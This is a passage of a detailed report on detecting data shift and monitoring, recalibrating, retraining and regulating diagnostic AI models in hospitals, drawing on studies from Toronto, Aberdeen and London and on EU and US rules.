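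Their method was also more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Part of the reason is that far fewer of the original patients were young. Replacing 5% of the sample with young patients raises their share from 6% to 10.7%, almost double, while replacing 30% with older patients raises theirs from 62% to 73.4%. The original shares do not explain all of the differences, because an increase in inpatients was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, even though inpatients were already more common.

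Larger samples have the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. On 10,000 test images, a classifier trained to tell old data from new needs to be right only 51% of the time to trigger an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which did not affect the accuracy of their digit classifier.

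Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs one test a day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If it tests 14 independent model outputs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each output would need a p-value below 0.36%. This keeps the chance of a false alarm in each round at or below 5%, but makes small shifts harder to detect.

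Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, are designed for repeated checks. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend them for hospital models. Suppose a model normally flags 10 of each day's 100 patients. Each day, a cumulative sum chart could add the number of flags minus 12 to a running total, reset the total to zero if it turns negative, and raise an alarm if it passes 10. If the average rises to 15 flags a day, the total grows by about 3 a day and passes 10 on about the fourth day. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but detect real changes later. Feng and colleagues also suggest first subtracting predictable variation, such as seasonal changes, so that it does not trigger alarms.

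### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled predictions

If a model suddenly flags more patients, the disease may have become more common. The share of patients it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Solving for π gives

π = (flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

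If a model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and it flags 17% of patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation, and note that epidemiologists used a version of it in the 1960s. With several diseases, the sensitivities and false positive rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and solving one equation for each class gives the estimated prevalences. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

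The estimate assumes label shift, in which P(x | y) stays the same, and therefore so do the model's sensitivity and false positive rate. A new scanner can break this assumption. If it raises the false positive rate to 15% while the prevalence stays at 10%, the model flags 21.5% of patients. The formula still uses the old false positive rate of 10% and gives a prevalence of 16.4%, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that the disease had become much more common.

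The estimate also needs a fairly large sample. If the model flags 17% of 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence is about 3% to 17%. With 2,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the full scores to find the prevalence under which those scores are most likely. This keeps information that a flag discards, but it treats the scores as probabilities, so they should be well calibrated.

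### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tested these methods on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 variables, including laboratory results and details of the admission, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they applied MMD to the model's outputs, because this combination had worked best on artificial changes to the records. The table lists what they found when they trained the model on one group of patients and compared that group with another.

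| Possible shift | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Men or women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care centres | Yes |
| Academic hospitals to community hospitals | No |
| Community hospitals to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
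| April 2020, the first wave | Yes |

The test could find a shift in only one direction, even though MMD gives the same distance whichever sample comes first, because it compared the outputs of a model trained on the source hospitals. Reversing the direction therefore also changed the model. Subasri and colleagues suggest that the difference may be related to the higher number of nursing-home patients at community hospitals, and to differences between the city and its suburbs. Another possible reason is that the academic model was trained on data from five hospitals, with more than twice as many admissions as the community model, which was trained on data from two.

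Moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.26. The changes in blood-test ordering lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Some of the detected shifts were therefore harmful, though the results for individual diagnoses may be based on only a few deaths.

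The team then compared ways of training a model for each hospital. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but this is too close to 0.04 to show that the specialised model was better. Fine-tuning on hospitals of the same type helped at every hospital except one, where the best model came from leaving out another academic hospital's data. The model did worse at academic hospitals as the team fine-tuned it on more community data, an example of forgetting.

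The team also simulated using the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, it tested the previous 14 days of data for a shift, and a detected shift could trigger further training. Updating the model this way worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings included a p-value threshold of 0.01, 1,000 admissions per test and training on the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long caused overfitting and forgetting. The team appears to have chosen these settings using the same 18 months in which it measured their benefit, so the advantage may be smaller in a new period.

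The paper reports that updating the model raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a fixed model during the pandemic. This figure is almost certainly an error. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the fixed model's AUROC would have to be 0.56 or lower, barely better than chance. But the fixed model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the paper describes, and none of the other reported losses is close to 0.44. The study therefore supports updating a model when its data shift, but gives no reliable estimate of the benefit.

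### Large shifts that do no harm

A large shift in the data can leave accuracy intact. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) took a network pretrained on pathology images and text and tested it on the Camelyon17 lymph node images without further training. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the two outside sites used different scanners. The table compares each outside site's shift with the normal variation between random samples of the reference images. The Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the data's usual spread.

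| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Both sites would have triggered an alarm, but the network lost accuracy only at the site with the Hamamatsu scanner. By one measure, the network did slightly better at the site with the larger shift.

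The features can shift without changing the model's prediction. As in the earlier scanner example, a change d in the features changes the last layer's weighted sum by w·d, where w is that layer's weights. If the weights are (2, 1) and a new scanner adds (1, −2) to the features, the sum changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the prediction stays the same.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made this kind of change in two chest X-ray networks by moving the features in directions that left every output the same. MMD raised an alarm in all six tests when applied to the features and in none when applied to the outputs. They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. Tests on the features raised an alarm in 97% of these cases, and tests on the outputs in 52%. With unaltered images, both raised false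 alarms 3–7% of the time.

Monitoring the outputs therefore avoids some irrelevant alarms, but it does not reliably measure harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide, with less than half the error of always guessing the average worsening. For predicting a fall in AUROC, it did worse than always guessing the average fall, and MMD on the features did best. This makes sense because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and a change that raises every patient's log-odds equally alters the probabilities but not the ranking.

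The two networks were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, but features could also shift without affecting the outputs in two stronger networks. All 30 alterations were artificial, so the alarm rates may differ for real scanners.

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Kore and colleagues' test detected a shift in the Mississauga X-rays, though with a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed. Their model's output covered 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. The AUROC measured only how well the model recognised those 14 findings, so it could stay high even though the model could not identify the new disease.

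Average performance can also stay nearly the same while performance on individual findings changes. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average performance measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for some findings changed more. A hospital can track each finding separately, but the results then vary more by chance, especially for rare findings, and staff have more charts to watch.

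### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, a hospital can estimate the model's accuracy without labels. Suppose the model gives 20 patients a score of 0.70 and 80 patients a score of 0.05, and flags everyone above 0.50. About 14 of the 20 flagged patients should be ill, as should about 4 of the 80 others, which leaves 76 healthy patients correctly unflagged. The estimated accuracy is therefore (14 + 76)/100 = 90%, the estimated sensitivity is 14/18 = 78%, and an estimated 70% of the flags are correct.

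The method works only while the probabilities remain correct. Suppose a new scanner makes some healthy tissue look suspicious, so that only 7 of the 20 flagged patients are ill. If the scores are the same as before, the estimates don't change, but the true accuracy is now 83%, the sensitivity is 64%, and only 35% of the flags are correct. The method also cannot detect a change in labelling, because the same images always produce the same scores and therefore the same estimates. Calibration can also get worse over the years, as it did in the kidney-damage models.

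Guan and Zhou use confidence more cautiously, as a warning sign rather than an estimate of accuracy. Their index is twice the average distance of the model's probabilities from 0.5, so it is 0 if every prediction is 0.5 and 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. The index fell by 0.05–0.06 at the site with the Hamamatsu scanner, where accuracy also fell, and rose by 0.09–0.12 at the site with the Philips scanner.

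The index was correct for both sites, but two sites are too few to show that it is reliable. Guan and Zhou got consistent results when they divided each site's images into 20 batches, but batches from the same scanner are not independent tests. Half of the images in every batch showed tumour. In a screening programme where 1% of patients are ill, the index would depend almost entirely on images from healthy patients and could stay high while the model missed most cancers. A model can also be confidently wrong, like the network that classified every lymph node image as normal after entropy minimisation.

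A hospital can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only 6–8% of the variation in error between images. They point out that a better error model might still give useful warnings.

### Late and selective labels

Labels are the only direct way to measure accuracy, but they often arrive late. Feng and colleagues give the examples of death and a second cancer, which may develop years after the prediction. Even in the Toronto study, where the outcome was death within two weeks, the team had to allow for delays in obtaining and reporting the labels.

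Labels can also be selective, because doctors investigate some patients more than others. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, the model flags 80 of them, and biopsies confirm all 80 cancers. If doctors soon find only 5 of the 20 cancers the model missed, the other 15 patients count as healthy until their cancers are found. The model then appears to have a sensitivity of 80/85, or 94%, instead of 80%.

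A model can change the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues discuss a warning system for dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors can often prevent with treatment. Suppose the system flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would develop low blood pressure if untreated. If treatment prevents 40 of these episodes, only 40 of the 100 flags appear correct. The system looks worse because doctors acted on its warnings, and retraining it on these outcomes could make it stop giving those warnings.

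Hospitals sometimes pay experts to label a small sample of cases instead of waiting for outcomes. This sample has to match the current mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients were once 90% men. The measured accuracy is 91%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true accuracy is 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that hospitals should monitor their data even when they also measure accuracy.

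Programs that extract labels from radiology reports can supply far more labels, but a shift can affect those programs too. If radiologists change how they word their reports, the model's measured accuracy can change even though the model performs as before. In the Boston VA study, using a different labelling program was enough to change the measured AUROC.

A hospital may have too few labelled cases to detect a moderate drop in performance, even if every label is correct. With 100 ill patients, the measured sensitivity is still uncertain by several percentage points in either direction, and where 1% of people are ill, the hospital has to screen about 10,000 people to find those 100.

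Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a classifier that tells old images from new ones to choose which cases to label. Experts label the images it most confidently identifies as new, and the hospital checks the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones and required far fewer labels than labelling every image. But the chosen images are the least familiar, so the model may be much less accurate on them than on the hospital's patients as a whole.

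## How is a model introduced, watched and updated in a hospital?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model often gets little evidence with it. Sivakumar and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), counted 717 radiology products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers had tested 208 of them (29%) clinically and only 33 (5%) prospectively, meaning on new patients instead of archived cases. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial radiology products in which 64% had no peer-reviewed evidence.

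Even good evidence for a model usually comes from other hospitals, so the first step is to run the model on the hospital's own past cases, whose outcomes are known, and measure sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients flagged. The cases should be consecutive patients, because adding extra ill patients to the sample makes false alarms look rarer than they are. It is also safer if someone other than the vendor does the analysis.

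### A software update in Aberdeen

*Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* describes how NHS Grampian (the local health service) and the University of Aberdeen worked with Kheiron Medical Technologies to test Kheiron's breast screening model, Mia, locally on past mammograms. Kheiron ran Mia without seeing the women's outcomes. University analysts then compared Mia's scores with the outcomes in a secure system that Kheiron could not enter.

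The main analysis covered 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. Routine screening had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests, but at Kheiron's preset threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7%. Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUROC of 0.95. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic machine in Aberdeen, the Selenia Dimensions. The Google model also recalled more women on this machine than on its predecessor.

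The team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations with outcomes so it could choose a local threshold. With the new threshold, Mia's recall rate still jumped partway through the period, on different dates for different machines. Every jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to the technical details stored with each image.

| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
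|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The update was almost certainly the cause, because Mia itself had not changed and a sudden change in the patients would not have coincided with the update dates of four separate machines. The update had no obvious effect on the human readers.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. There were so few cancers after the update that the team had to supply 35 extra cases. The table shows the results on 45,444 examinations outside the set used to choose the thresholds.

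| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers recalled | 298 of 303 | 277 of 303 | 261 of 303 |

With the local thresholds, Mia made about 16,000 fewer recalls but missed 21 more cancers. Its recall rate was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts. Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

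Routine screening had found all 303 cancers in the table, so the comparison excludes any that Mia would have detected but the readers missed. Some of the cancers that the readers missed appeared later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Mia would have recalled 47 of 138 women with interval cancers.

### Choosing the threshold

Other developers also use local cases to set the threshold. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two English screening centres to do this, and said it would do the same before any clinical use. The researchers then excluded those women from the study, because testing a threshold on the cases used to choose it gives overly favourable results.

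Staff capacity also limits the choice of threshold. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital that used the Mirai model to select women for faster follow-up. The team analysed 114,229 past local mammograms and set the threshold to select the 10% of women with the highest scores, partly because the clinic could handle that workload. They expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 women selected.

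### A silent period

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients and staff record its output, but the doctors treating those patients do not see it. This tests the model on current machines and patients, and tests the hospital's data connections.

In the silent London trial of the Google model, Kelly and colleagues did not yet have the women's outcomes after two weeks, so they compared recall rates. They wanted the model's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. They also wanted arbitration, the further review that settles disagreements between readers, to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. Even after they changed the threshold, the model's recall rate was well above the limit at one of the two services, where it would have needed another adjustment before live use.

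Recall rates are only a rough guide, because a model can recall the right number of women but the wrong ones. Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent run of Mia in South Birmingham. In that time, the human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer.

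### How many cases reveal a fall in sensitivity?

Suppose a model's sensitivity has been p₀, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to p₁. The approximate number of ill patients it needs is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)²/0.1², or about 69.

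The table converts this into screening time for a service like Aberdeen's, which screened 17,421 women in about seven months of 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The table assumes that screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, the rate in the earlier Aberdeen data.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Women screened | Time |
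|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2,500 | 1 month |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 8,600 | 3½ months |
| 90% to 85% | 252 | 31,500 | 13 months |

These figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it also has to estimate that from past cases, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 157 cancers from before the fall and 157 from after it. Interval cancers take up to three more years to appear.

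Checking a model's performance in separate groups of patients takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a hospital needs 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each group to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. They put this at 10,000–15,000 examinations, but their main dataset had about 7.6 such cancers per 1,000 examinations, and at that rate it would take roughly 20,000–26,000.

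A change in the recall rate shows up far sooner, because every woman screened counts towards it. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes 252 women, or about three days of screening in Aberdeen. A hospital can therefore check every few days whether the share of patients flagged has changed, but may be able to check sensitivity only once a year.

### Release

The 2023 GEMINI study in Aberdeen was a cautious first release of a newer version of Mia. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If Mia flagged a case for recall and they did not, the case went to a further human review. An error by Mia could therefore cause an unnecessary review or recall, but every woman still had the normal double reading.

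The AI model Mia read the mammograms of 10,889 women and flagged 1,345 of them for an extra review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds.

De Vries and colleagues paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the study. Kheiron had advised recalibrating Mia before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so they used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. The difference may be natural variation, or the machines' software may have changed before the pause.

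The team also found that the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached Mia because an old coding error ended the computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Mia did not read another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. A hospital that measures accuracy only on the images a model has read would miss these gaps, so it should also count the patients for whom the model gave no result.

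### Feedback loops

Once doctors can see a model's output, it can influence the diagnoses that the hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose 100 screened patients have cancer, and the model flags 82 of them. Doctors confirm all 82 and find some of the other 18 themselves. The table shows what happens if they come to trust the model and look less closely at images it has not flagged.

| | Doctors read every image closely | Doctors rely on the model |
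|---|---|---|
| Cancers the model flags | 82 | 82 |
| Other cancers doctors find | 8 | 2 |
| Known cancers | 90 | 84 |
| Measured sensitivity | 91% | 98% |
| True sensitivity | 82% | 82% |

The model appears to improve because the doctors are missing more cancers. If the hospital then retrains it on these records, the training set will include 16 patients with cancer who are labelled healthy. The model may learn to miss similar cancers, and doctors who rely on it will find even fewer of them.

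Successful treatment can instead make correct warnings look false, as it did when doctors prevented the blood-pressure episodes a model had predicted. Comparing the model with human readers also becomes less informative after release. The London team used the human recall rate as a target, but its readers could not see the model's output. If readers can see the output and start to copy it, their recall rate and the model's will converge even if both are wrong.

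GEMINI avoided most of this problem by withholding Mia's output until the readers had decided. A hospital that shows the model's output from the start could have doctors read a random sample of cases without it, and use later diagnoses to find cancers that everyone missed. It should also record whether the doctor saw the output before deciding, and what treatment followed.

Readers may also perform differently because they know about a study. During GEMINI, readers doing routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in the earlier Aberdeen data, and recalled slightly fewer women. De Vries and colleagues list three possible reasons: the readers' awareness of the study, natural variation, and longer gaps between screenings after the pandemic.

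### Recalibrate, retrain, roll back or withdraw

When monitoring reveals a problem, the right response depends on the cause.

| What staff find | Likely response |
|---|---|
| The share flagged has changed, but the ranking of patients is still good | Choose a new threshold or recalibrate |
| The ranking is worse on images from a new machine | Check how the images are prepared, then retrain |
| Accuracy fell after an update to the model | Roll back to the previous version |
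| The model is missing serious disease and nobody knows why | Stop using it while staff investigate |

Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds will be enough for moderate changes, and that retraining will be needed only after substantial changes in how the images are made. In the simulated updates in Toronto, retraining the model after a shift in the data worked better than retraining it on a fixed schedule.

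Rolling back works only if the hospital or vendor has kept the old version with its threshold and image-processing settings. Rolling back would not have helped in Aberdeen, where the mammography machines changed while the same version of Mia was in use.

A new version of a model can also make an old threshold unsuitable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on 737 screen-detected cancers. The older version gave 87.1% of them a high risk score, and the newer version gave 93.5% a high score. This is an improvement only if the newer version does not also give high scores to many more healthy women. A hospital can check by running both versions on the same stored cases, then running the new version alongside the old one without showing the new version's results to clinicians.

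Models that a vendor hosts remotely can change without any action by the hospital. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions several months apart, and answered 25.5% of them differently the second time. Some of those differences may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day. A hospital still needs to know which version produced each result, and needs notice before the vendor replaces that version.

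Withdrawing a model is harder if the hospital has already reduced its staff. De Vries and colleagues estimate that their main workflow for Mia, which was partly simulated, could cut human readings by up to 31%. If a service cut its readers' hours by the full 31%, returning to full double reading would give the remaining staff 45% more readings to do. The same problem arises when a vendor retires a product. A hospital should plan for withdrawal before it releases a model, and keep the model's records afterwards so that staff can trace patients affected by an error.

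### Automatic monitoring and retraining

Software can automate part of this cycle. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system in which a language model takes written instructions and directs other programs to test an image classifier. If any performance measure has fallen by more than 5%, the system fine-tunes the classifier. Tzanis and Klontzas tested it on 18 networks, using five public datasets of MRI, CT and X-ray images. The system fine-tuned eight of the networks, which in the worst cases brought their scores back close to the original level.

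However, only one dataset, of chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, compared images from different periods. In the other four, the "new" images were a random part of the same collection, so there was no shift, yet these datasets produced six of the eight alarms. The system checks several measures for each class of image, so chance alone can easily make one of them fall by 5%.

One of the six alarms was unlikely to be due to chance because the drop in performance was so large. On CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19, a network's sensitivity for one class fell from 0.922 to 0.175. The other networks tested on those scans triggered no alarm, so this network was probably unstable or a processing step had gone wrong. Automatic fine-tuning restored the score, but it could also have hidden a fault that someone should have investigated.

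On the chest X-rays from different periods, one network's sensitivity fell by 40.6% for one class and rose by 20.3% for the other. A misplaced threshold produces this pattern, so moving it might have fixed much of the problem without retraining.

ReclAIm needs correct labels for the new images, and hospitals often get these late or not at all. Tzanis and Klontzas did not test whether fine-tuning caused forgetting. The prototype also does not yet track which version is in use, information needed to roll back an update. They recommend that a person approve each update. Checking a network took about 20 seconds and fine-tuning it about five minutes, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

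### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

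For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above a stated level. Extending the model to another disease would probably need a new application. Tzanis and Klontzas interpret the guidance as a recognition that continuous monitoring is needed. But a plan for what the manufacturer may change does not by itself ensure that anyone measures the model's accuracy at a particular hospital.

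The European Union's Medical Device Regulation generally covers diagnostic software and requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most diagnostic AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. These rules could give a manufacturer a reason to avoid a major update even when an old model needs one.

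These duties may still change. A new clause, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt rules that limit duplicate requirements where device law already gives equal protection. A wider revision of device law, still under negotiation, would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, the same source reports. For now, one combined assessment will cover both the AI Act and device law, according to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices.

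Great Britain has its own device rules. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* describes the proposed EU revision as broadly moving closer to current British policy. The national breast screening programme is stricter than device law because it requires two human readers. Kelly and colleagues note that its guidelines would have to change before a model could replace one of them. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that a larger trial, EDITH, will evaluate AI at screening sites across the UK.

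### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned product?

A regulator authorises a specific manufacturer's product. A hospital that fine-tunes the product creates a version that the manufacturer has not tested and that the manufacturer's change control plan does not automatically cover. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. These include some that few hospitals are equipped to meet, such as preparing technical documentation and arranging a conformity assessment.

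Choosing a threshold within the manufacturer's limits is less likely to count as a modification than retraining is, because the network stays the same. In the Aberdeen and London evaluations, the developers' staff helped set the thresholds, and nobody retrained the network on local cases. Contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many vendors would let a hospital retrain their products.

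A contract should state who may change the weights and the threshold, who tests the changes, and who can order a rollback. It should also require the vendor to warn the hospital before updating the model, and the hospital to warn the vendor before updating its scanners, since neither otherwise knows when the other will make a change.

### What smaller hospitals can afford

A hospital that sees 25 patients with a disease each year would need almost three years to collect the 69 cases in the calculation above. The Aberdeen team warned that many centres would struggle to gather enough data to set their own thresholds, or would lack the expertise. They suggested a national system for testing models and setting thresholds. Hospitals with the same scanner, software version and model could also pool their results if they checked that their patients and labels were similar.

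Some checks take so few resources that almost any hospital can do them. Staff can count how many patients the model flags each week and how many images it fails to process, and check whether either number changes after a software update. They can also keep a fixed set of past cases and run every new version of the model on it.

Staff cannot use stored images to test the effect of a scanner update, because those images were taken before it. For this, de Vries and colleagues suggest realistic breast phantoms, objects that imitate a breast. Staff could image the same phantom before and after an update and compare the model's scores.

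Even simple monitoring requires digital records, but eight of the nine UK screening services where Kelly and colleagues interviewed staff still used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next.
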